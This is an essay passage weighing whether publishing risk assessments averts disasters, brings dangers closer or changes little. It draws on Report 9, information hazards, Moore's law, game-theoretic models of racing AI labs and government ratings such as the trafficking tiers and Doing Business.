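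For individual computers, though, engineers had better evidence than a comparison between countries, because they could set the clock on a test system forward to January 2000. If a payroll program crashed in the test, they knew how it would have behaved without the repair. But such tests could not show how far the failures would have spread, or how many of them a technician could have fixed in an hour on the first working day of the year. The warnings therefore very probably prevented a large number of faults. It is much less certain that they prevented a catastrophe, and some of the money spent was probably wasted.

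### Report 9

On 16 March 2020, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues at Imperial College London published *Report 9*, which simulated the spread of COVID-19 among individual people in Britain and the United States who met at home, school, work and in the wider community. They assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others on average. If nobody did anything, they expected 81% of the population to catch the virus, with about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. They expected peak demand for critical-care beds to be more than 30 times the supply.

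They called this scenario unlikely in the sentence that introduced it, since it assumed that governments would impose no controls and people would not change their behaviour on their own. The more important results concerned *mitigation*, which means slowing an epidemic without stopping it. The best mitigation policy they found was to isolate people with symptoms, quarantine their households, and have the over-70s keep their distance from others. This would halve deaths and cut peak demand for critical care by two-thirds, but peak demand would still be eight times what hospitals could provide even with extra beds. They therefore recommended *suppression*, which means measures strong enough to make case numbers fall.

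The British government had been following a mitigation strategy, so the report was a warning about its current plan, and Schubert's complaint about warnings that nobody needs to heed does not apply. The government changed course immediately and within days had adopted almost all of the measures the team recommended. In *How models change the world*, the philosopher Lucie White calls the report "pivotal" in steering the British response.

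*Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (van Basshuysen, White and colleagues, 2021) describes the Imperial paper's effects on scientific advisers, politicians and the public. Its account of the advisers draws on work by Jonathan Birch. In early March 2020 the government's scientific advisory group, SAGE, was listing measures and leaving ministers to choose their own goals. By 9 March it was endorsing a goal but leaving the choice of measures open. It first discussed the Imperial paper on 16 March, and two days later it recommended a single measure, the immediate closure of schools. Birch suggests that a graph in the Imperial paper may have first shown some members how far demand for critical care would exceed the number of beds.

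The effect on the public is harder to establish, as van Basshuysen and colleagues acknowledge. In Germany, for much of the pandemic, a household could meet only one additional person at a time. Someone could obey this rule by seeing a different friend every night or the same friend all winter, and the virus would spread very differently. People's choices presumably depended on how dangerous they thought the virus was, which they learned partly from published projections. These choices also affect how well social distancing works, and the Imperial model's results are especially sensitive to its setting for that. Publishing the results could therefore change the true value of one of the model's inputs.

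Without Report 9, Britain would certainly not have had 510,000 deaths. Studies cited by van Basshuysen and colleagues found that people in many places were already reducing their contacts before any government told them to. China and South Korea had also brought the epidemic under control for the time being, so the British government would still have had examples to copy. Wighton, in *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths*, reports a later Imperial College estimate of the effect of the restrictions. But that estimate compares the restrictions with no intervention at all, so it does not measure what a warning contributed.

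A more modest claim, that the report made the government act sooner, is easier to defend. If infections double every five days, a week's delay multiplies them by about 2.6, so deciding even a few days earlier could have saved many lives. Some of this influence did not depend on publication. Ferguson and colleagues wrote that their modelling had already informed policy "in recent weeks", so officials would have known some of the results even if the public had never seen them.

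Averting one harm can also mean accepting others. Ferguson and colleagues did not analyze the economic and ethical harms of suppression, though they noted that these were enormous. Van Basshuysen and colleagues add that models of deaths and hospital beds may have drawn attention away from economic and psychological harms.

### The preparedness paradox

Ferguson and colleagues published what van Basshuysen and colleagues call *projections*, which are conditional forecasts, for each of several policies. Their report helped to determine which policy the government adopted, but this did not make any of the projections wrong. Far fewer people died in the first wave than in the scenario without controls, and critics cited this as proof that the Imperial model was too pessimistic. However, they were comparing what happened under a lockdown with a projection of what would happen without one.

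The critics' mistake is an example of the *preparedness paradox*, in which successful precautions keep the harm small and people then conclude that the danger was small. In another example, the American commentator Matt Walsh noted in 2022 that nobody talked about the ozone hole or acid rain any more, and suggested that neither had ever been worth worrying about.

A forecaster need not lose much credibility when people heed a warning and no disaster follows. Suppose a reader thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be reliable or to be an alarmist who invents dangers. The forecaster announces a 90% chance of disaster unless people take precautions. People take them, which cuts the risk to 5% if the danger is real, and no disaster follows. The chance of this outcome was 95% if the forecaster is reliable and 100% if the danger was invented. The reader's confidence that the forecaster is reliable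 should therefore fall from 50% to about 49%.

A reader who forgets about the precautions will assume that, if the forecaster was reliable, there was only a 10% chance of avoiding disaster. When no disaster comes, this reader's confidence that the forecaster is reliable falls from 50% to about 9%. The forecaster will then find it very hard to get this reader to act on the next warning.

Something like this may have happened in Britain. In September 2020, as a second wave was building, SAGE called for a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown, and the government refused. Van Basshuysen and colleagues think it possible that doubts about the Imperial projections were one reason, though the effect of these doubts would be hard to separate from that of the first lockdown's cost and people's weariness with restrictions.

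Forecasters can make the mistake less likely by saying in advance what they expect under each policy, and by asking to be judged on the policy that governments adopt. This doesn't fully solve the problem for COVID-19 models, because some of the criticism of them as too pessimistic was fair. Friedman and colleagues, who compared the accuracy of mortality models in 2021, suggested that models of this type tend to overestimate transmission because governments and individuals change their behaviour as things get worse. This is Schubert's first cause of sleepwalk bias, in a field where forecasters could check their results within weeks.

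Van Basshuysen and colleagues argue that people may consider a model's effects when judging in hindsight how useful it was. They give the example of a doctor who tells a patient that he will probably die of a heart attack within ten years unless he stops smoking and drinking and exercises more. If the patient changes his habits and lives, nobody thinks less of the doctor. But they reject building or choosing a model for the effect it will have, which they call "wishful modelling", because it would give people good reason to stop trusting models. The same objection applies to Schubert's suggestion that flat predictions of disaster may be more effective than warnings. A forecaster who exaggerates on purpose really is an alarmist, and the reader in the calculation above would be right to lose confidence.

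### Selective lists

By this calculation, the absence of a disaster after effective precautions is hardly any evidence against the forecaster, but defenders of warnings can't count it in the forecaster's favour either, because an invented danger would have had the same outcome. A list of predicted disasters that never came may include some that people averted, some that they escaped by luck, and some that were never going to happen.

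One reader of Schubert's post quoted a list by the cartoonist Scott Adams, who claimed that humanity always finds a way to avoid a slow-moving disaster that it can see coming. His examples were mass starvation, nuclear war, the exhaustion of oil and American government debt. Other readers replied that Malthus had warned of starvation only if population grew without limit, which it had not done. They said nuclear war was not a good example of people foreseeing a disaster and preventing it, because it had come very close several times and the Soviet Union then collapsed to everyone's surprise. They added that the debt was still growing.

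Skeptics of this view list cases in which warnings failed. Diplomats had more than a month to prevent the First World War and didn't. Fishing fleets wrecked major fisheries even though people saw it coming, and carbon emissions continued after decades of warnings about the climate. Each side remembers the cases that support its view, such as ozone for people who think warnings work and cod for people who think they fail. Neither side could ever list a failed warning about human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

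Schubert replied that he had claimed only that forecasters expect people to sleepwalk into disaster more often than they do, not that people always avert disasters. An example of sleepwalking does not refute his claim. Suppose forecasters give 100 disasters an average probability of 60%. They were too pessimistic if 40 happen and too optimistic if 80 happen, but in both cases there are examples of disasters that happened and disasters that were averted. Testing the claim would require a representative sample of past predictions, including the forgotten ones. One reader proposed collecting such a sample but thought it would be hard.

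He also described sleepwalk bias as a *pro tanto* consideration, meaning one that counts for something but can be outweighed. He said there might be stronger reasons for pessimism, and that people might on balance be too optimistic about existential risk. This makes his position hard to refute, but also much weaker than the confident case for publishing. Someone deciding whether to publish a particular assessment needs to know how much the consideration counts in that case.

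In April 2016, Schubert added to his post a list of conditions under which people are more likely to sleepwalk into a catastrophe. It may arrive too fast for anyone to react. It may be hard to observe, or people may be unsure whether it will happen at all, as with the financial crisis of 2008 and possibly with artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work). Voters may see it but find other concerns more pressing. Conflict may prevent action, as in 1914, or each party may leave the effort to others, as with climate change. The problem may also be technically harder than people first thought. Schubert guessed that forecasters pay too little attention to these differences, and so expect too much sleepwalking in some cases and too little in others.

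Publishing an assessment is most useful when people have not noticed the danger or do not take it seriously, as with CFCs in 1974 and, to some extent, hospital beds in March 2020. Coordination failure is a different obstacle, since the actors may already understand the danger well.

Publication might still help in such a case, as the history of ozone protection suggests. A manufacturer that gave up CFCs alone would have risked losing customers to competitors while doing little for the atmosphere, and a single country would have faced much the same problem. The published science persuaded governments to act together and restrict every manufacturer's production.

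## The view that publishing a danger can bring it closer

Governments could restrict every CFC manufacturer at once, but in many other cases nobody has that power, and each actor decides for itself whether to hold back. Someone who reads an accurate account of a danger may then stop holding back, try to cause the harm, or speed up to match a forecast.

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) lists several dozen ways true information can do damage. He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when people spread, or might spread, true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm." Someone can therefore agree with an entire risk assessment and still think that publishing it is dangerous.

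### Norms that depend on expectations

Bostrom defines a norm hazard as any information that could disrupt the shared expectations behind a norm "for the worse." In his example, people in a society with little corruption may prosper most by being honest, trusting others and following the official rules, but people who behaved like that in a very corrupt society would be "suckers". Someone who learns that corruption is more common than they had thought therefore has a reason to become more corrupt, even if they would much rather live in an honest society.

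Bribery can be an assurance game played by a whole population, so true information about how many people take bribes can push a society from honesty to corruption.

Publication can have this effect even when everybody already knows the facts. Bostrom uses the term *recognition hazard* for cases where a social fiction survives only as long as nobody publicly acknowledges what everyone knows. His example is two gentlemen in a small room, one of whom breaks wind while both pretend not to notice. Similarly, the members of a treaty may each suspect that others are cheating and still comply because nobody has said so openly. Even if a published assessment contained nothing new about the cheating, each member would learn that all the others now knew about it too, and might expect them to stop complying.

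In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, fear of retaliation can keep two rivals cooperating, but Bostrom points out that this cooperation can unravel if they learn how many rounds are left. Neither fears retaliation in the last round, so both defect. Since both will defect then, neither has a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A trusted forecast of exactly when a rivalry will end could therefore destroy cooperation long before that date. A vaguer forecast should do less damage, because the reasoning depends on both sides knowing which round is the last.

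Bostrom's last relevant example concerns people who learn from each other's choices. Hundreds of drivers on their way to a music festival reach a junction where vandals have damaged the signs. Each driver remembers the route with a two-in-three chance of being right. One time in nine, the first two cars both turn the wrong way. The third driver sensibly follows them, because two drivers' choices are better evidence than one memory, and everyone behind does the same. If thick fog had hidden the cars in front, each driver would have relied on memory, and about two-thirds would have arrived. Similarly, if the first firms to drop a safety rule had misjudged it, a true report that they had dropped it could lead other firms to repeat their mistake.

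Bostrom shows in his paper that these harms are possible, but he does not try to estimate how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of information.

### Ten firms and a safety rule

An invented example shows when an accurate report weakens a norm and when it strengthens one. Ten firms are supposed to follow a costly safety rule that nobody enforces. Two always comply and two never do. The other six are *conditional cooperators*, which comply only if they expect enough other firms to, in this case at least five. There are two stable outcomes. Eight firms comply if the six expect one another to comply, and only two comply if the six expect one another not to.

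Suppose that four of the six conditional firms have stopped complying because they heard a false rumour that hardly anyone complied. The other two have not heard the rumour or noticed that the four stopped, and still think that seven other firms comply. An inspector correctly counts four complying firms and publishes the figure. The two conditional firms that still comply each learn that only three others do, and stop. The four that had already stopped learn that four others comply, which is one too few for them to resume. Publishing the report has cut the number of complying firms from four to two.

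Suppose instead that the rumour reached only two of the six conditional firms, so that six firms still comply, and the inspector publishes this figure. The two lapsed firms learn that six others comply, and they resume complying. The four conditional firms that never lapsed learn that five others comply, which is just enough for them to continue. The number of complying firms rises from six to eight.

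Both reports were accurate, and both corrected a mistake. In the first case, two firms were complying only because they overestimated the others' compliance, and in the second, two firms had stopped complying only because they underestimated it. The inspector could not have predicted either effect from the count alone, because the effect depended on what the firms had believed before. If they had already known the true figure, they would have acted on it, and the report would have changed nothing.

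The effect also depends on how many other firms must comply before a conditional firm will. If each had needed only three others, the report that four firms complied would have kept the last two conditional firms complying and brought the other four back, for a total of eight. An inspector would rarely know this number, and firms might not know their own until they had to decide.

In the first case, the inspector could be tempted to lie. If the inspector falsely announced that eight firms complied and everyone believed it, the four lapsed firms would comply again and the announcement would come true, at least until the firms found out and stopped trusting the inspector.

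The example assumes that people behave like the six conditional firms. Researchers have tested this assumption, for instance in a field experiment on bribery in Lagos.

### Drawing the attention of people who want to do harm

Some readers of a risk assessment may want the harm to happen. Bostrom defines an *attention hazard* as the extra risk that comes from merely drawing attention to especially potent ideas or data, even if they are already "known". Someone who wants to cause harm has to find a good method among countless possible ones. Experts who publish their worst fears shorten that search, and the better they are at identifying their side's weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy. A publication can therefore add to the risk even if everything in it was already in a library.

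The best-known evidence for this is a message about biological weapons that Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, sent to al-Qaeda's military chief, Muhammad Atif, on 15 April 1999. The journalist Alan Cullison found it on a computer he bought in Kabul and published it in 2004. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes al-Zawahiri as writing that al-Qaeda had noticed these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them", since Western officials kept voicing the worry that they were easy to make.

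The message deserves weight because al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to mislead him. But al-Qaeda's general interest in weapons of mass destruction had other sources. Harmouch (2026) attributes its work on them to a longstanding ambition that its leaders saw as an obligation. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* reports, based on a manuscript attributed to a member of the group's ruling council, that the leaders first wanted such weapons to deter the United States.

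People also disagree about what caught al-Qaeda's attention. One suggestion is that it was William Cohen, the American defence secretary, holding up a bag of sugar on television in November 1997 to illustrate the danger of anthrax. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced its interest to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas. If Tenet is right, news of a real attack mattered more than any warning, and nobody could have kept that attack secret.

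The most likely reading is that Western warnings steered al-Qaeda's existing ambition towards one kind of weapon. That is still an attention hazard, but a smaller one than people sometimes claim. Lewis, Millett and colleagues write in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018) that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its programme, which is a somewhat stronger claim than the message can support. The programme began in May 1999 with a budget of only $2,000 to $4,000, and the group had to abandon its laboratory after the American-led intervention of October 2001.

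Lewis and colleagues give a second example, from between the world wars. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons at Geneva, Japan took this as a sign that those powers thought the weapons were useful, and developed and used its own. In both examples, the warning or ban was a sincere attempt to reduce the danger.

Two examples cannot show how often this happens. Cullison came across al-Zawahiri's message by luck, and most people who plan attacks leave no record of where they got the idea. There would also usually be no record of someone who read a warning, saw how well prepared the defenders were, and gave up.

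### Forecasts that become targets

A forecast of rapid progress can speed up that progress if competitors treat it as the pace they have to match. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. He extended the trend for ten years, from about 60 components to about 64,000. In Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore*, a 1997 interview, he said he had mainly wanted to persuade people that chips would make electronics cheap, and that the forecast's precision had not mattered to his argument. It nevertheless became what he called "a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they had to keep up with it to remain competitive and put in the effort to do so. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* quotes his later remark that Moore's law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than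 just recording its progress".

Each company was reacting to where it expected the others to be. A chipmaker that expects its rivals to double their chips' capacity in two years cannot safely plan to take three, even if every company would have been content with three. Moore thought the curve had also strengthened his competitors. Japanese chipmakers had found it hard to plan while the industry seemed to move in random directions, and they became formidable once they could see where it was going.

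The same thing could happen with a technology that, unlike denser chips, is dangerous in itself. If a respected forecaster announces that a dangerous capability will arrive within five years, each rival may budget to have it by then. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that optimistic forecasts of artificial general intelligence attract money and talent and so may bring it sooner, while pessimistic ones may slow it by discouraging investment. Their main precedent is Moore's Law, and they do not measure the effect of any AI forecast. Critics of *race framing*, which describes technological development as a contest that one side must win, have a similar worry.

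Moore's Law is a weaker precedent than it looks. Mollick (2006) shows that it was a series of different laws, which people revised as the industry changed. The revisions made it look like a single accurate prediction and exaggerated the power of the original forecast. Chipmakers also had their own reason to pack in more components, because up to a point a denser chip cost less per component. Moore had based his first forecast on this.

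In his second forecast, made in 1975, Moore predicted that the doubling time would lengthen from one year to two by about 1980. He expected the faster pace to last until then partly because of a new type of memory chip then in development. That chip failed because natural background radiation disrupted it, and the slowdown came almost immediately. Publishing the forecast did not keep the industry at a pace the technology could not support. However, the industry had not yet organised itself around Moore's law, so this case does not show how strong the effect of publishing forecasts became later.

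That organisation took a lot of work. According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), Intel could keep to Moore's law only if other companies developed the necessary materials and equipment, so Moore and his closest associates promoted it heavily throughout the industry. They also set up the national and international roadmaps that fixed the direction and pace of future work. A forecast that nobody promotes after publication seems much less likely to become a target.

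### When people coordinate on a published probability

Moore's Law worked as a target because everyone in the industry looked at the same curve. Game theorists call such a shared reference point a *focal point*. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens, and the public reads the price as the event's probability. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, tries to state when that price becomes a focal point.

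Nechepurenko expects self-fulfilling effects to be most likely under five conditions:

- The price change lasts, and it comes from many traders who mostly agree on the direction.
- The news behind it shifts opinion in many places at once.
- The people who react are mainly donors, party leaders and journalists, and ordinary voters matter less.
- No strong rival signal, such as a set of polls, points people elsewhere.
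- Journalists cite this market more than its competitors.

Two events from the 2024 American presidential election illustrate the first condition. After the June debate, the price of a contract on Donald Trump's victory rose by about 11 percentage points, but four hours later it was only 2 points above where it had started. After the attempt to assassinate Trump in July, the price again rose by about 11 points and stayed there. Nechepurenko predicts that the second rise would have had much more influence on donors and party leaders. The prediction depends on an index based partly on rough estimates, and the paper does not measure what donors and party leaders did afterward.

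On this account, a forecast is most likely to defeat itself when the predicted outcome seems so certain that its supporters stop campaigning or don't vote, or when the forecast is very visible and rouses opponents of that outcome. Betting markets gave Remain about a 75% chance on the day of the 2016 Brexit referendum, and forecasts that October gave Hillary Clinton an 84–90% chance of becoming president, but both lost. Nechepurenko treats these cases as only suggestive because many other things affected the results, and also concedes that nobody can observe beforehand which direction the effect will take and that its size is an open question.

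About half the electorate wants the likely winner of an election to win, but almost nobody wants a disaster. Publishing a high probability of disaster should therefore mostly rouse people to prevent it, because the disaster has almost no supporters who could grow complacent. Publishing a low probability could make everybody complacent. This difference from elections supports the view that warnings help prevent disasters.

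A report on whether rivals are keeping an agreement meets most of the conditions for a self-fulfilling effect if one trusted body produces it and nobody publishes a competing account. Only a few decision-makers need to react to it, and each badly wants to know what the others will do.

### The cost of secrecy

Keeping a danger secret can also make it worse, because the people who would defend against it do not learn about it either. Lewis and colleagues argue that both openness and secrecy can backfire, and cite a case from 2013 in which researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. The researchers withheld its genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because no antitoxin was available. This made the toxin harder to misuse, but it also severely limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment and made the original findings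 harder to check. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they contradicted those findings on both the sequence and the antitoxins, and the danger turned out to be smaller than it had seemed.

Secrecy can also lead well-meaning people to cause harm by accident. In 2001 Australian scientists looking for a way to control mice unexpectedly made a mouse virus more dangerous. The Australian government favoured publication largely because another group might otherwise do something similar with a worse virus without realising the risk. Others thought the result should have stayed unpublished.

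Trying to hide something after people have heard of it often makes matters worse. Bostrom notes that an enemy who discovers the attempt may conclude that the idea is valuable. He gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

Lewis and colleagues suggest that whether to publish should depend partly on who the likely attackers are. A few highly capable attackers have probably already found anything that is easy to discover, so publishing it mainly helps defenders. If the likely attackers are numerous and unskilled, publishing even an easily discovered idea can be risky, because many of them would never have found it themselves. When the degree of hazard is uncertain, Lewis and colleagues usually favour caution, because underestimating a hazard tends to do more harm than overestimating it. They add that information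 that clarifies the hazard is then very valuable. In the toxin case, that information came from sharing samples with other laboratories.

Their argument concerns people who might misuse biology, but a similar one applies to norm hazards. In the first version of the ten-firm example, silence keeps two firms complying only until they discover the truth. Meanwhile, people who work near the six firms that ignore the rule may not know they are in danger, and a regulator who thinks eight firms comply has little reason to act.

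Suppose that publishing the true figure of four has probability *p* of making the regulator enforce the rule on all ten firms, and that otherwise the number of complying firms falls to two. The average number complying after publication is 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 8*p*. This is more than four if *p* is above one quarter, so an inspector who wants as many firms as possible to comply should publish in that case, but should hesitate if the regulator has ignored every previous report.

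## The view that publication alone changes little

If a regulator has ignored every previous report on firms breaking a safety rule, another accurate count of those firms will probably change nothing. The regulator already had the information but lacked a reason, or the power, to use it. People who hold the third view of publication think most warnings are like this.

This view is consistent with everyone acting sensibly. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a rival who fully understands the danger still does better by going ahead. The people creating a danger also often know more about it than those who warn them. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) points out that AI companies spent years warning that their own technology could become extremely dangerous while their business grew enormously.

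### The gap between warning and response

Researchers have built many systems to forecast wars and mass killings, often assuming that better forecasts would bring quicker action. The forecasts improved, but forecasters still complain that governments rarely use them, a problem called the *warning-response gap*. In *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*, George and Holl (1997) accept that preventive action needs early warning, but argue that leaders often don't welcome a warning. A leader who takes it seriously may have to make an expensive or unpopular decision, and so has a motive to doubt it or wait for more evidence.

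Rwanda is the standard example. In January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations force there, cabled headquarters that an informant had described hidden weapons and a plan to exterminate the Tutsi minority. He intended to seize the weapons, but headquarters forbade it. The killing began in April, and two weeks later the Security Council voted to cut the force from about 2,500 to 270. Secrecy cannot explain that vote, because newspapers were already reporting the massacres, though it might help explain the January decision, since Dallaire's cable was confidential. The United States had lost 18 soldiers in Somalia six months before the vote and did not want another African mission.

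In *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts* (2019), Meyer, De Franco and Otto ask when a warning gets foreign policy-makers to pay attention, change their minds and act. Their book, *Warning about war* (2020), compares the United States, Britain, Germany and three international organisations over four conflicts: Rwanda, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. They object to the habit of blaming failed warnings on unreceptive leaders without political will. They argue that success also depends on the kind of conflict, the political context, and the relationship between the warner and the recipient.

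The disagreement matters for publication because a better messenger or clearer evidence can make a warning more persuasive, but neither will move a government that believes the warning and prefers to do nothing. Warnings fail in both ways. In Rwanda, the failure in January may have been due to an unpersuasive warning, and the failure in April to unwillingness to act. Neither study can be used to estimate how often warnings fail. The book covers four conflicts that all took place, so it leaves out any wars that warnings prevented.

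### Two laboratories with private warnings

Rivals may also ignore a warning because they suspect a trick. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, describes two competing AI laboratories. Each has its own early warning system and cannot see the other's evidence. Each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to disclose its evidence to its rival. In the paper's first result, both labs set too high a threshold of risk for acting, because they fear losing their position in the race. Even a compelling warning then fails to produce joint action. The paper calls this a *hysteresis trap*. Hysteresis is the dependence of a system's present state on its past.

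An invented example shows how such a trap can work. Each lab would lose 100 in a catastrophe. A lab spends 10 to run a safety project. One project halves the chance of catastrophe, and two remove it. A lab that runs a project alone also falls behind and loses another 30. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if no lab runs a project.

- If the rival is not running a project, a lab expects to lose 100*p* by doing nothing and 50*p* + 40 by acting. It acts only if *p* is above 80%.
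- If the rival is running a project, a lab expects to lose 50*p* by doing nothing and 10 by acting. It acts if *p* is above 20%.

Both labs would be better off with two projects than with none whenever *p* is above 10%. But if they start with no projects and their warnings rise from 5% to 70%, neither acts. If an earlier scare had led both to start projects, they would continue them even if *p* fell to 30%. The same warning therefore has different effects depending on what the labs were already doing.

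In this example the labs believe the warning completely and still ignore it. At a 70% risk, each lab needs a reason to expect the other to start, as in any assurance game. The example becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the lab that stays in the race gains the 30 that the other loses. Each lab would then start only if the risk were above 80%, whatever its rival did, so reassurance would not help.

The model's second result is that a lab can destroy its rival's trust in the evidence it shares by sharing only the most alarming evidence. A lab may do this because it wants its rival to take a danger seriously. Suppose lab A runs ten tests, each of which gives an alarming result 60% of the time if the danger is real and 20% of the time if it is not. Lab B initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is real. One alarming result from a test picked at random should raise B's estimate to 43%.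 But if B knows that A ran ten tests and picked the most alarming result, the same result should raise B's estimate only to about 22%, because ten tests of a harmless system would produce at least one alarming result 89% of the time.

If six of the ten tests were alarming, sharing all ten results should have raised B's estimate to 92%. A wasted very strong evidence by trying to make the danger look worse. B also has reason to be suspicious from the start, because A gains if B slows down.

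The paper concludes that a warning is most credible when the rival will soon be able to check the evidence itself. If B could soon run the same tests, it knows that A would risk being caught exaggerating. A rival far behind cannot catch an exaggeration, and one that has already run the tests does not need the warning. A lab with a long lead will therefore see some dangers first but be least able to convince others of them.

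The model shows what calculating labs would do under its assumptions, but it includes no data on real labs. Publication could also have more effect under its second result than under its first. Independent testers could avoid the suspicion that A faces by publishing every result, including the reassuring ones, although both labs might then believe the results and still wait for each other.

### Warnings that leave the payoffs alone

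Some people expect that a limited AI disaster, often called a *warning shot*, would persuade governments and companies where reports had failed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a winner-takes-all race and finds that such a disaster would have little effect unless it changed the players' payoffs, for instance by leading governments to make developers liable for harm. If each player trusted itself more than its rival to develop the technology safely, the disaster would even speed up the race. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, which covers cases such as AI-caused pandemics and attacks on infrastructure, also says it is quite plausible that no warning shot will bring an adequate response.

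Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies similar reasoning to a policy. Each lab in the model gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. In an illustrative calibration, three racing labs get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, while a common rule would extend it to 69 months. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which several AI companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but does not limit speed. In the model, the accord does not slow the race because each lab gains as much from speed as before.

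In the same model, publication is very effective if every lab releases its capability findings at once. All the labs then slow to the coordinated pace, because none can get ahead. Sharing findings this way removes the reward for being fast, while an audit report describes the danger but leaves that reward in place.

Warnings have more influence in a model with different assumptions. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can each pause, race or develop at any speed in between, where a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. Higher risk favours restraint in that model, so a credible report that the risk was higher than the firms had thought could slow them without any new rule. The report would need to come early, because two equally advanced firms pause when their systems are slightly more capable than is safe, but race when their systems are far beyond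 that point.

People playing such a game for real stakes may pay more attention to their rival than to the risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the rival's behaviour and the player's position in the race were central to whether players chose unsafe development. The researchers found this in analyses they had not planned in advance, and the race was short and simplified.

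### Ratings of governments

Published ratings allow a better test than models or famous failures. They cover many governments and show each year which ones lack a particular measure, so researchers can see which of those governments then adopt it.

A US government report has graded other countries' efforts against human trafficking since 2001. Tier 1 is for governments that meet minimum standards, Tier 2 for those that fall short but are making significant efforts, and Tier 3 for those that do neither. A Watch List, added in 2004, covers countries at risk of dropping from Tier 2 to Tier 3. In *Politics by Number* (2015), Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons tracked when countries made trafficking a crime, controlling for other influences. Countries were more likely to do so when the report included them, and also when it placed them on the Watch List.

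This result is a problem for the view that publication alone changes little. A Tier 3 country can lose some American aid, though presidents often waive the penalty, but a country on the Watch List loses nothing immediately. It may still fear being downgraded, particularly since a 2008 law that moves countries to Tier 3 if they stay on the list too long, unless the State Department grants a waiver. American embassies also privately press governments about their ratings. The study therefore shows that a powerful state's rating can work without the state imposing a penalty, but it does not show that information works by itself.

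Another objection is that Washington did not assign grades at random, so the countries it put on the Watch List may have differed from the others in ways that also made a new law more likely. A government can also pass a law without enforcing it. Political pressure can also influence the grades. Reuters reported in 2015 that the State Department's trafficking experts had disagreed with its diplomats over 17 countries' grades and had won only three of those disputes. Malaysia moved up from Tier 3 that year, while Washington was negotiating a trade agreement with it.

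The World Bank's *Doing Business* reports carried no penalties. From 2003 the Bank measured the procedures, time and fees a standard imaginary company would face in tasks such as starting up and getting a building permit, and from 2005 it ranked countries on the results. In *The Power of Ranking* (2019), Doshi, Kelley and Simmons concluded that governments changed their regulations in response to being publicly ranked. They drew on media coverage, data on reforms, an experiment with American investors and a case study of India. India made the ranking a national goal and rose from 142nd in the report published in 2014 to 63rd in the one published in 2019.

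Even here, governments had reasons beyond embarrassment to care about the ranking. They believed investors read it, and an American aid agency, the Millennium Challenge Corporation, used some of the Bank's data on starting a business to choose which countries to fund. The Bank itself also offered loans and advice. It stopped publishing the reports in 2021, after an outside investigation found that staff had altered data under pressure. In one case the changes kept China at 78th instead of 85th. The Bank's chief executive at the time disputed the investigators' account of her part. China's government evidently cared enough about its rank to put pressure on the Bank, but this improved its rank without any reform.

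The end of the ranking is a poor test of whether it had been driving reform. If it had, reform should have slowed when the ranking stopped. But the Bank suspended the reports in August 2020, during the pandemic, when governments were rewriting business rules for unrelated reasons.

The clearest evidence about penalties comes from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets legally non-binding standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It publishes a grey list of countries with serious deficiencies and a much shorter blacklist of the worst cases. Julia Morse, in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), found that listing significantly increased the number of countries with laws against terrorist financing. She traced the effect to international banks, which made staying on the list expensive by moving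 money away from listed countries.

Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper that grey-listing cut capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of a country's GDP. Some of that loss may reflect problems that investors had already noticed, but a finance minister who reads the list still has much more at stake than the country's reputation.

Morse's account gives both sides of the argument something. The list is only information, and publishing it changed what governments did. It worked because a third group, the banks, had their own reasons to act on it and the power to impose a cost. A list of equally deficient countries that no bank cared about would presumably have done much less. (Bank stress tests also work partly through investors, although there the publisher can often order the bank to raise capital as well.)

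### Changes made to suit the score

A government can improve its rating without improving what the rating is meant to measure. The World Bank's Doing Business report described the rules for companies in a country's largest city, or its two largest in very populous countries. For India this meant Delhi and Mumbai, so a reform there could raise the national rank while firms elsewhere saw no change. In *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (2015), Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared the Bank's figures with surveys of real firms. The time officially required was a poor guide to the time firms said they had spent, which varied widely within the same country. Many firms were evidently making deals with officials instead of following the rules.

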